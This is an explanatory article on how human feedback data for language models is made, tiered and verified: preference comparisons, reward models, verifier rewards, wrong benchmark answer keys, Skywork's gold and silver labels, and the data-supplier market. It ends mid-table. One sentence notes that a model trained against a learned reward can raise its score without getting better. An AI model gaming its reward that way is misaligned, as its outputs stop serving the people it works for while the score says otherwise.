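# Quality tiers of human feedback data and how verification defines ground truth

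## What feedback data is and how it becomes a reward

Feedback data is the human-made material from which a language model learns what a good output is. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The resulting model is fluent, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions because it has only learned to continue text such as web pages. In later stages, called post-training, the developer adds examples of good answers, judgements of which answer is better, stored solutions to problems, software tests and lists of grading criteria. The people who produce this material, called labellers, include crowd workers, specialists and ordinary users who click a thumbs-up button. Developers rank the data in tiers by how much they trust it, for reasons that depend on what each kind of data does in training.

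### One prompt, three kinds of data

GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, contains a question about two neighbours, Marin and Nancy, who each eat 4 apples a day. The model has to say how many apples they eat in 30 days. Together they eat 8 a day, so the answer is 240.

Suppose a developer gives this prompt to a labeller and asks her to write a good answer. She writes out the two steps and ends with 240, and her text is called a demonstration. The developer then trains the model to assign a higher probability to her words when given the prompt, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The model is still learning to predict text word by word, as before, but from much better text. It picks up the whole answer, including the layout and tone, and nothing in the data marks which part made the answer good.

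Another labeller receives two outputs that the model has already written. Output A shows the working and gives 240, while output B gives only 240. He picks A, and the developer stores the prompt, both outputs and his choice as a comparison. Much of the appeal is that he doesn't have to write anything. Lambert observes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The choice is only relative, though, so he could still have picked an output if both had been wrong. Lambert notes that the label often means only that the chosen answer was better than the alternatives, for instance clearer, safer or less incorrect. Some projects ask labellers how much better one output is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers usually reduce this to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

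A third person supplies the reference answer, a single number stored with the prompt. A program checks whether the model's final number matches it, and the model never imitates the reference answer itself. For programming tasks, software tests check the model's answer instead. For questions with no single right answer, an expert may write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria.

Combining demonstrations with comparisons became standard after *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI built InstructGPT. About 40 contractors did the labelling, with about 13,000 prompts in the demonstration set and 33,000 in the comparison set. Another 31,000 prompts had no human labels and were used only for practice in the last stage of training. Open recipes added answer keys later. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues,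 2024) describes training models first on prompt-and-answer pairs, then on preferences, and finally on problems with checkable answers. Much of that data was synthetic, and the human share has continued to change. According to Lambert, human effort apart from comparisons now goes mainly into writing prompts and into tasks at the edge of what models can do. Nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI preference labels used for the latest models.

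### From comparisons to a score

Each comparison covers only two outputs, but during training the model keeps writing new ones that no labeller has seen. Developers therefore use the comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, that can score any output. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a copy of their fine-tuned language model, changed to return a number instead of the next word.

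The link between scores and human choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers A to B. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the difference is 2, and the reward model predicts a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of −2 gives 0.12.

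Scores of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88. Only the difference between scores is meaningful, so a single score does not show whether an output is good. Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero point by hand, by shifting all scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0.

The reward model learns its scores by minimising a loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. If A scores 2 points higher than B, the model gives A a probability of 0.88, so a label for A produces a loss of 0.13 and a label for B a loss of 2.13. Each label also shifts the difference in scores towards the chosen output, with a strength equal to the probability that the model gave to the other output. A label for A therefore raises the difference with strength 0.12, and a label for B lowers it with strength 0.88. If labellers choose A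 in 88 per cent of cases, these shifts cancel and the difference settles at 2. The difference therefore encodes how often people choose one output over the other, expressed as log odds. It does not measure how much better the output is, and the loss formula has no term for whether the output is true.

To gather comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank 4 to 9 outputs at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. In a separate experiment, they split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of labellers in their training groups 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of labellers in the group left out 69.6 per cent of the time. The labellers agreed with one another at about the same rate.

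The scores then become the reward. The language model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty when the model drifted too far from its fine-tuned starting point, because a model trained hard against a learned score can find outputs that raise the score without being any better. Lambert explains in his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that this happens because a learned reward model is a noisy proxy. His argument for using one anyway is that people use preferences when there is no right answer, as in the choice between two poems about a goldfish.

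### Rewards from a verifier

Where a program can check the answer, the developer doesn't need a reward model. Lambert and colleagues named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. For each prompt, the model generates a group of answers, say eight. A verifier, which is a program or model that compares an output with a reference answer, test or proof, gives each answer a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The most common algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the reasoning, because the model tries its own approaches and training reinforces those that lead to a passing answer.

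The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) credits RLVR with removing the subjectivity of human preferences. This fairly describes the checking step, which returns the same verdict every time, but a person or another model must first write the answer key. *DE-Venus* (2026), which describes a framework for RLVR with limited data, treats this as the method's bottleneck because verified answers are expensive and existing ones may be unreliable.

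### Ground truth is what the procedure treats as correct

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) reproduces the line of code that sets the reward in nanochat, a small open-source program for training chat models. The reward is 1.0 if the extracted answer equals a variable named "ground_truth", and 0.0 otherwise. That variable holds whatever number is in the data file. Ground truth in this sense is whatever a training or testing procedure treats as correct, which may differ from what is actually correct. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) writes $y^*(x)$ for the true solution to a prompt and $\tilde{y}(x)$ for the training label, which may be wrong. The verifier has access only to $\tilde{y}(x)$.

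The GSM8K key for the apples problem is 150, but the correct answer is 240. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found the error by looking for questions on which stronger models were more likely to disagree with the key, then reading the suspicious ones by hand. The reference solution in effect has Nancy eating one apple a day, and 5 apples a day for 30 days makes 150.

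Suppose a developer trains on this item and the model produces eight answers, seven of them 240 and one 150. The verifier gives the seven right answers 0 and the wrong one 1. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the normalized reward is about +2.65 for the wrong answer and −0.38 for each right answer. The update makes 150 more likely and 240 less likely, even though the verifier worked as its programmer intended. If all eight answers had been 240, every reward would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the item. Yang and colleagues point out that training reinforces a wrong label only if the model can produce it.

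A wrong answer key is only one reason ground truth can differ from the truth. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes wrong keys from ambiguous questions and from grading faults, such as a grader that accepts "4" and rejects "4.00". A key can also be right but incomplete. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) drew 20 answers at random from those that earlier researchers had marked as incorrect, and found that 8 were correct. Some matched a valid solution the key did not list, and others were in a format the checking program did not recognise. These errors are false rejects, in which a verifier fails a right answer. The opposite error, passing a wrong answer, is a false accept.

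Some questions are so badly posed that no answer key could be right. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cite a GSM8K problem that starts with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. When they cleaned samples from fourteen text benchmarks, they removed 310 questions as badly posed and corrected the answers to only 26. Their samples came from test sets, and training sets may have a different mix, but the ratio suggests that a developer who only corrects answer keys will miss most of the flawed questions.

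### Three questions inside the word "quality"

When developers call a label high-quality, they may mean that a competent person made it, that other people would have given the same label, or that it is true. These properties often occur together, so it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

A competent labeller can still produce a wrong label. Anyone who can multiply is competent to write the key to the apples problem, but that key is wrong. Selecting labellers also doesn't guarantee that they will agree. Ouyang and colleagues screened their main group for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful outputs. Members of that group agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 77.3 per cent for a separate, unscreened group from the same vendors. The difference may only reflect who happened to be in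 each group, but it doesn't suggest that screening produced consensus.

Agreement doesn't guarantee truth. In one GSM8K problem, a man hires a carriage for four hours, with the first hour free. The first paid hour costs 15 dollars and each hour after that is "twice the cost". If the price doubles every hour, he pays 105 dollars. If every later hour costs twice the first paid one, he pays 75 dollars, the answer in the key. Land and Bikel report that 107 of 134 models chose 105. The majority answer shows how most readers, in this case models, interpret the sentence, but the problem has no single true answer until somebody specifies which reading is meant.

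It is harder to say what would make a comparison true. A preference between two goldfish poems can be sincere or careless, but no fact about the poems makes it right or wrong. It is more useful to ask whose preference was recorded. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their labellers were not the users who had written the prompts, so a labeller's choice could differ from what the user wanted. Many comparisons do depend on facts, however. Land and Bikel describe a pair from RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, in which the prompt asks for a program in the Shakespeare Programming Language, whose code reads like the script of a play. The benchmark's "better" answer contains code in Brainfuck, a language whose commands are single punctuation marks, while the "worse" answer uses the language the user asked for. RM-Bench's makers had checked the answers in that part of the benchmark by hand,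 but the error remained.

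## How developers sort feedback data into quality tiers

Checking every label for competence, agreement and truth would cost too much, so developers record a few signs of quality and use those to sort their data into tiers. They might use top-tier labels to test a reward model and cheaper labels to train it. Developers have no common standard for these tiers, and they use words such as "gold" and "high-quality" for labels that have passed quite different checks.

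### Signs of quality

The labeller's qualifications are the easiest sign of quality to record. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes about 40,000 comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA collected from paid labellers. Labellers needed a relevant degree to judge answers on science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge answers in Chinese or Korean. The requirements were lower for labellers of general questions.

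Labels from credentialed annotators aren't suitable for every purpose. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on only the software engineers' comparisons and another on only the science and mathematics comparisons, then tested both on pairs of correct and incorrect programs. The model trained on the engineers' labels did worse, although it had nearly twice as much data. It scored 65.5 per cent against 68.5 on the code part of RM-Bench, and 54.8 against 66.7 on the coding part of JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues say this is probably because NVIDIA had told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, whereas the benchmarks measure only correctness.

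Developers also sort data by the number and kind of checks it received. NVIDIA had three to five people label each pair independently. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that labellers at Skywork AI had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code before they decided. Repeated labelling catches careless choices, while a search can also correct a mistake that all the labellers share.

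Another sign is whether a person or a model made the label, though the distinction has blurred. NVIDIA let its labellers search the web but banned language-model tools. Skywork AI gave its labellers access to models such as GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues still call the result human annotation because a person made the final judgement.

The quality of a comparison depends on the outputs as well as the label. Lambert explains that comparisons work best when the outputs come from the model in training or a closely related one, because different models write in different patterns. Even a correct and careful comparison of two outputs from an old model may therefore be of little use to a developer today.

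### Strength of preference in Llama 3

Some developers sort comparisons by how strongly the labeller preferred one output. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this for its Llama 3 models. Labellers picked the better of two answers and rated the strength of their preference on four levels. They could also improve the answer they had picked, so some prompts had three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Meta then trained only on pairs with the two strongest levels of preference.

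The Bradley–Terry formula gives one possible reason to drop weak preferences. When people would split evenly on a pair of responses, a single label still pushes the two scores apart, and chance determines which one goes up. Most pairs get too few labels for these shifts to cancel. But dropping weak preferences leaves the reward model with fewer close comparisons to train on, and it will have to judge more of them as the language model improves.

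The strength of a preference also depends on the models being compared. *Llama 2* (2023) covers over a million comparisons that Meta collected in 14 weekly batches. As the chat models improved, labellers gave fewer strong preferences and more often found the two answers nearly equal. A fixed cut-off for preference strength would have discarded a growing share of each batch, even if the labellers were as careful as before.

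How strongly labellers prefer one answer may also depend on the company that manages them. In NVIDIA's data, labellers from Scale AI judged the general, science and code questions, and mostly marked one answer as clearly better. Labellers from another company, Translated, judged the multilingual questions, and their combined ratings were most often near a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its labellers to give firmer judgements, and add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave less difference between the answers. Either way, a rule that kept only strong preferences would remove more of Translated's work.

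Meta also found that a stricter filter can make a dataset worse. For code, earlier versions of Llama 3 scored each training example, with one point available for correctness and one for style, and the team kept only examples that earned both. Benchmark results fell at first, mainly because the filter removed too many examples with difficult prompts. The team then revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. When Meta removed some near-duplicate conversations, it ranked them by a quality score multiplied by a difficulty score, which also makes hard examples more likely to be kept.

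These schemes can't be converted into one another because each sorts by a different property. For example, a chemist might compare two explanations of a reaction, ask a language model about one of the steps, and decide that the first explanation is slightly better. Skywork AI could count this judgment as a gold label. The same judgment would break NVIDIA's rule against language-model tools, and Meta's Llama 3 team would have left the pair out of training because the preference was weak.

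### NVIDIA's ratings of public datasets

Wang and colleagues apply tiers to whole datasets. They rate public preference datasets as good, moderate or poor in quality and divide them into three generations. They explain their reasons but set no numerical threshold for any rating.

Wang and colleagues give poor ratings to the earliest general-purpose datasets, HH-RLHF (2022) and Open Assistant (2023), because the outputs came from a narrow choice of relatively weak models, or the labels came from crowd workers or volunteers with few quality controls. The prompts also tended to be simple, because models of that time couldn't do much with harder ones.

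Developers tried two remedies in late 2023. UltraFeedback, which gets a moderate rating, and Nectar used GPT-4 instead of human labellers. NVIDIA's HelpSteer kept human labellers but gave them fuller guidelines and a training course, admitted only those who passed preliminary assignments, and added manual reviews of their work. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-4's accuracy limits the quality of any dataset it labels. They put that accuracy at 86.0 per cent on RewardBench, an older benchmark for reward models, and note that GPT-4 also favours its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. The accuracy figure is weak evidence, since they later dismiss RewardBench as no longer relevant. However, one of their reasons is that GPT-4 itself determined which answer counted as correct in some pairs, which would tend to raise its score.

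Three datasets from late 2024, the last generation before HelpSteer3, all get a good rating. For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA collected several independent labels per pair and removed outliers. Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference combine selected parts of older datasets, and they are rated good even though models made some of their labels.

NVIDIA also rates its own HelpSteer3-Preference as good, and it is the only dataset in the comparison with top marks for quality, diversity and language coverage. NVIDIA has an obvious interest in the result, since it is grading its own product alongside its competitors'. The ratings can be compared with results from Liu and colleagues, although their study wasn't designed for that purpose. They trained a separate reward model in the same way on each of nearly 40 public datasets and averaged each model's accuracy over seven benchmarks.

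| Dataset | Who made the labels | NVIDIA's quality rating | Average score in Skywork AI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (harmlessness part only) | People | Poor | 44.8 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Moderate | 68.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | Good | 63.6 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | Good | 68.2 |

The result for HH-RLHF fits its poor rating, though it covers only part of that dataset. The other results don't fit the ratings as well, since UltraFeedback finished slightly ahead of HelpSteer3 and well ahead of HelpSteer2. Size may partly explain this, because HelpSteer2-Preference has only 9,125 pairs, less than a quarter as many as HelpSteer3-Preference. The order also changes with the benchmark. The HelpSteer3 model was better than the UltraFeedback model at predicting which answer people would prefer (65.5 per cent to 64.4) but worse at picking correct answers (59.6 per cent to 61.8).

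Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two models and vote. A reward model trained on a large set of these votes had the highest score for predicting human preferences, 69.4 per cent, but the benchmark for that skill consists of votes from the same website. The model's average over the seven benchmarks was only 61.7. A developer who wants to please the site's visitors would put the votes in a high tier, while one who wants correct answers would put them in a lower one.

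### Gold and silver labels in Skywork-Reward-V2

Lambert calls preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of training. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases of human preferences for training models. Companies discard much of the data they buy, and Lambert expects quality problems to be more common in a new supplier's early batches.

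Liu and colleagues give an unusually complete account of a system with gold and silver tiers. A gold label has passed the project's strictest check, which here is verification by a person. A silver label comes from language models given examples of gold labels, and no person checks it individually.

Skywork AI started with 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. In over 99 per cent of them, a model had written the prompt, the outputs or both. Every comparison already had a label, so Skywork AI had to find out which labels to trust.

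Language models first wrote a description of each pair in a smaller pool. Each description gave the type of task, whether the preference was objective or subjective, how controversial it was, what qualities a user would want, and how to judge the pair. People checked 500 of the descriptions. They agreed with the type of task in 96.2 per cent of cases and with the objective-or-subjective label in 87.4 per cent. They also edited the descriptions attached to gold labels.

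The team then took 80,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset as a seed. People verified some of the labels to form the first gold set, and models verified others to form the first silver set. The first stage then repeated the same loop eight times.

The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and reserved the gold labels for choosing the model's best version. Reliable labels matter for this choice because a developer who tests a reward model on doubtful labels can't tell whether the model or the label is wrong.

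**Choosing what to label next.** For every gold pair, the reward model gives a probability $p$ that the output preferred by the labeller is the better one. The system uses $p$ to decide how many similar pairs, $k$, to fetch from the pool of unverified data:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The brackets mean the result is rounded up. If the reward model gets a gold pair wrong, with a probability of 0.3 for example, the system fetches eight similar pairs. If it gets the pair right with a probability of 0.6, the system fetches four, since $8 \times 0.4 = 3.2$. At 0.88 it fetches only one. To measure similarity, the system turns each prompt and its description into a list of numbers and looks for the closest matches. New labels therefore go mainly to the kinds of question that the reward model gets wrong or answers with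 low confidence.

To label each fetched pair, the system finds up to eight similar gold pairs and includes them as examples in the instructions for a group of language models. The models judge the fetched pair with its two outputs in random order. The system combines repeated answers from each model, then merges the results across models so that one model's bias has less influence. These labels join the silver set, while new labels from people join the gold set, and the loop starts again with a new reward model.

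By the end of the first stage, the team had roughly a million pairs. The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions without human involvement. It used the best reward model from the first stage and a gold reward model, which the team trained only on labels that people had verified.

The two models supported different filters. The first kept a pair's original label if the best reward model gave that label a probability above 0.5, and otherwise sent the pair to the language models for a new judgement. The second kept the label if the gold reward model and either the best reward model or the language models agreed with it. About 5 million pairs passed the second filter without a new description or label. The finished dataset contained 26 million pairs. The team also experimented with swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in the 14 million discarded pairs.

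Prices explain much of this design. Each gold label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated 10 to 70 cents. Fewer than 20 trained labellers, including some of the researchers, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. The total was roughly 100,000 labels, or about 0.4 per cent of the size of the finished dataset. For budgeting, Liu and colleagues assume 50 cents for a gold label, 5 cents for a silver one and 1 cent for a pair that only goes through the automatic filter. At those prices, 50,000 dollars buys either 100,000 gold labels or a mix of 50,000 gold labels, 250,000 silver labels and 1.25 million filtered pairs.

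### What human checking added

Liu and colleagues tested how much the information and tools given to labellers mattered. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on the benchmarks and added pairs that people had checked in one of three ways. When labellers saw only the conversation and the two outputs, the score rose by 0.4. When they also had the descriptions and guidance for each pair, it rose by 1.1. Under the full protocol, which let them use search engines and language models, it rose by 3.2.

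The same labellers worked on three separate sets of pairs so that they couldn't rely on remembered answers. Reward models trained on these sets before the experiment differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 may therefore reflect only differences between the sets, while the gain of 3.2 is much larger than those differences. In this experiment, labellers' unaided choices added little, and most of the improvement came when they could check facts and code.

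A separate experiment compared people with models. Filtering a sample with language models alone raised the score by only 0.1, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge could be chance. Human checking raised it by 2.3 over the starting model, and showing gold examples to the model labellers added another 0.9. Both experiments covered only the first of the eight rounds because repeating the whole process for every variant would have taken too long.

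Another comparison, which used an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, tracks the scores through all eight rounds. In this comparison, the variant without people had no second stage.

| How the team treated the pairs | Seed data | After round 1 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the original labels | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered with models only | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with people and models | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
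| As above, and reversed the labels of rejected pairs | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

Filtering with models alone gained 3.2 points over the eight rounds, so the figure of 0.1 from a single round understates what it can do. With people involved, the gain was 8.0 points. The last row shows that many discarded pairs were still useful once the team reversed their labels, although Liu and colleagues didn't examine those pairs closely and warn that some may be noisy.

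More data didn't make up for the lack of checking. In the second stage, adding another 12 million pairs with their original labels made the reward model no better than the one trained on the seed data. Similarly, in the test of public datasets, a reward model trained on all of them together averaged 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8 per cent of the early dataset, beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

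It is harder to say that correct labels caused the improvement, because curation also changed which pairs were in the training set. The retrieval rule added more questions of the kinds that were difficult for the reward model, and labellers discarded pairs they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues observe that benchmark pairs also tend to have a clear winner. A reward model trained mostly on clear cases may do well on such a benchmark partly because it resembles the training data.

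The case for human labels may also weaken as models improve. The early rounds used older language models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Liu and colleagues later combined all the models from the project, including newer ones, into a single judge and tested it on the same benchmarks. The judge averaged 86.0, below the 88.6 of their best reward model, but it scored higher on both benchmarks devoted to correct answers. The reward model scored higher on the other five, which deal more with preferences, safety and style.

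All these scores measure how well a reward model chooses between finished answers, but a reward model that chooses well doesn't always train a language model well. Liu and colleagues therefore used their 8-billion-parameter reward model to train a Llama 3.1 model of the same size. The trained model averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 when an older Skywork reward model supplied the reward and 33.2 before reinforcement learning. This supports the pipeline as a whole, but it can't show how much the gold labels contributed. The chat benchmarks also use language models to grade the answers.

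### What a gold label means in this system

The gold tier is only loosely "human", because labellers had help from language models. To save time, the team had models judge many objective pairs in advance, and labellers saw a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" while reading the answers. A labeller may accept such a verdict without much thought, even under a rule that forbids full reliance on models. Labelling without these verdicts also had a drawback, since Liu and colleagues found that models with tools were more reliable than their labellers on mathematics and code.

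They also compared labels from several methods with the existing gold labels. People without language-model tools agreed with the gold labels on 81 per cent of objective pairs, while models guided by retrieved gold examples agreed on 93 per cent. The guided models had an advantage in reproducing the gold labels, because people had made those labels with help from models and the guided models also copied gold examples. Their higher agreement therefore doesn't show that they were more accurate.

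The gold labels are also not a fair sample of human preferences, because the team prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs and asked labellers to follow the guidance for each pair instead of their own taste. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out minority preferences. Following the guidance makes sense for factual questions, but on questions of taste the label records how well an answer meets a guideline that a language model drafted.

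An error in the gold set could also spread widely, because developers use the same labels to select the best reward model, choose which pairs to label next, provide examples for the model labellers and train the gold reward model. If the small group who labelled the gold set shared a habit, such as favouring long answers, each step could pass it on without exposing it. Outside benchmarks offer some reassurance about this habit. On RM-Bench pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the better answer 86.5 per cent of the time, compared with 54.0 per cent for the best previous open model.

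Liu and colleagues asked people to judge a random sample from the large pool that no person had labelled. People agreed with 86 per cent of the labels that the two reward models together had kept, and with 92 per cent of those they had reversed. When two older reward models were used as a filter in the same way, the figures were 71 and 60 per cent.

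## Who supplies the data

Fewer than 20 people, including some of Skywork AI's own researchers, made the company's gold labels. A group that small can't cover medicine, law, accounting and the many other fields in which developers want their models to work, so developers also rely on crowd workers, specialists hired through other companies, and their products' users.

### What each group can judge

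Crowd workers take short tasks through an online platform and usually need no special qualification. In 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry, Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president of the large American data supplier Mercor, recalls that early tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk included sorting spam and marking stop signs in pictures for self-driving cars. Any careful person can do this work, and a second person can check it at a glance. Crowd workers can also judge which of two answers is clearer or more polite, but not whether a contract clause would hold up in court.

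A lawyer can judge a legal clause, and she also knows things that rarely appear on the public web, such as why she cut one sentence of a draft and kept the next. She can only judge work in her own field, so a developer needs a different specialist for each kind of work. Mahapatra says a good Python programmer is no longer enough, because the model now has to learn how that programmer connects several tools inside a company's customer-management system.

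A developer's own staff know what the training is for and can see whether the data helped. 硅星人Pro cites an unnamed source who claims that nine in ten researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek do data-related work. Staff at such companies may also label data while they wait for access to chips.

Users are the best judges of whether an answer was what they wanted, and developers can turn their ratings into a reward. But someone who asks a chatbot a medical question often can't tell whether the answer is right. Chinese developers also buy records of what users do, paying 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's actions in an app and around 10,000 for a complete record of a work task, according to people in the industry. These records contain the person's choices but seldom the reasons for them, so suppliers hire specialists to add the reasons.

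### One task inside a supplier

The most detailed account of specialist work comes from Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 workers for *The Verge* and *New York Magazine*. 凤凰网 also published his report in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). One worker, whom he calls Katya, had lost her content marketing work to ChatGPT. She answered a copywriting ad that offered $45 an hour or more and linked to Mercor.

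A program named Melvin interviewed Katya through her laptop, asking specific questions about her CV. Contrary Research, which publishes research for investors, describes Mercor's automated interview as a 20-minute structured video assessment. Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2 per cent of applicants, according to the Turkish news site Bianet. That rate depends as much on how many people apply as on how good they are. An interview mainly tests whether someone can talk about a field, whereas NVIDIA required labellers for its first HelpSteer dataset to pass preliminary assignments.

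A few weeks later, Mercor offered Katya a job. She had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software. She then joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were already working. For each task, she wrote a question that a user might ask, an ideal answer, and a rubric setting out what made the answer ideal. One task took several hours and then went to other workers for review.

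Other projects divide these steps further. Dzieza met people who write rubrics, people who grade other people's rubrics, and people who use them to grade a chatbot. Some write the ideal answer, which the industry calls a "golden output". Others explain each step towards that answer in the style of a model's written reasoning. An answer is called "golden" because it serves as an example to follow, which doesn't guarantee that it has passed a strict check.

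Developers often want only tasks that their current model fails. Workers call these "stumpers", and they are hard to write. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge AI, writes problems that he believes no model will solve for two years, then sees ChatGPT produce an answer in half an hour. The requirement can also introduce errors into the answer key, because a model may seem to fail when the question is ambiguous or the worker's own answer is wrong, as in the apples problem. A reviewer has to rule out both before accepting the task as hard.

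The largest projects simulate a whole workplace. Mercor puts lawyers, consultants or bankers into teams, gives them email accounts and calendars, and has them role-play a business problem, such as whether a fictional mining company should enter the data-centre business. Each team produces a hundred or more files, and one worker recalled spending 16 hours a day on them for several days. A second team then uses the files to write tasks that a model fails when working inside the fictional company.

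The supplier delivers the finished tasks to the client, which pays an agreed price per task or project. Chinese developers have become stricter buyers, according to 硅星人Pro. They run ablations, training with and without a dataset and comparing the results, and they blacklist suppliers whose data is disordered. An ablation can show that a dataset is useless, but it doesn't identify the wrong labels in a useful one. Buyers may also rework 100,000 purchased items into 300,000 variants, so an error they miss at acceptance can appear in several variants.

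### The market in late 2026

Mercor announced in November 2026 that it had raised 750 million dollars at a valuation of 20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. In the announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), co-founder and chief executive Brendan Foody claims "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train models. Other figures from Mercor are much smaller. Foody told the magazine Fast Company that the network had over 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Mercor has also said that about 30,000 professionals work in a given week. These numbers come from different months and may count different groups, but five million people can hardly all have regular work through Mercor.

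NDTV reports in *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* that Foody claims annualised gross revenue of 3 billion dollars for Mercor. He multiplies the latest month's sales of 250 million by twelve, and the total includes money that Mercor passes on to its workers. The Information obtained a financial document with firmer numbers, which 茄子 (2026) summarises in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor took in 614 million dollars in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from companies that develop AI models. About two thirds of revenue goes to contractors, which would leave Mercor roughly 200 million for that half-year.

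The same summary names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as Mercor's main clients, along with newer developers such as Thinking Machines Lab. Mercor now wants to sell to ordinary businesses too. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) describes a plan to build private tests of AI agents from each customer's own work. Mercor has also bought Deeptune, a start-up that recreates business software for agents to practise on.

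Surge AI supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, according to Fast Company, and has grown without venture capital. In June 2025, Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to join Meta. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, interprets the appointment as a turn towards business customers. Two smaller rivals, Handshake and micro1, have grown quickly, according to a TechCrunch story reported by Inc. Russia.

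| Supplier | Revenue | Workforce | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion a year, gross (company claim, November 2026) | Over 5 million in its network (company claim) | $20 billion (2026 funding round) |
| Surge AI | About $1.2 billion in 2024 (Forbes) | Hundreds of thousands (Fast Company) | About $24 billion (Forbes estimate) |
| Scale AI | No figure | Over 700,000 graduates (company claim) | About $29 billion (Meta's 2025 investment) |
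| Handshake | Over $1 billion a year, gross (TechCrunch) | No figure | No figure |
| micro1 | $500 million a year, gross (TechCrunch) | No figure | $500 million (2025 funding round) |

According to Inc. Russia, micro1 keeps 150 to 200 million dollars of its 500 million in gross revenue after paying its workers. The publication also writes that micro1 keeps 60 to 70 per cent of gross revenue, which contradicts the first figure. That percentage is probably the share it pays out. The company earns far higher margins, 80 to 90 per cent, on data that it can sell to several clients. A developer that buys such a dataset may therefore be training on the same material as its competitors.

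China has its own data suppliers, which 硅星人Pro puts six months to a year behind the American ones. One supplier, UniPat, was less than a year old when reports in September 2026 said it was negotiating a funding round at a $2.5 billion valuation. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba have bought more data from outside suppliers this year, while the team behind the Kimi models rarely buys any.

### Pay by kind of work

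Most published pay figures come from the suppliers. Dagens PS collected the following rates from Mercor's advertisements and summary of job-site data.

| Kind of work | Dollars an hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
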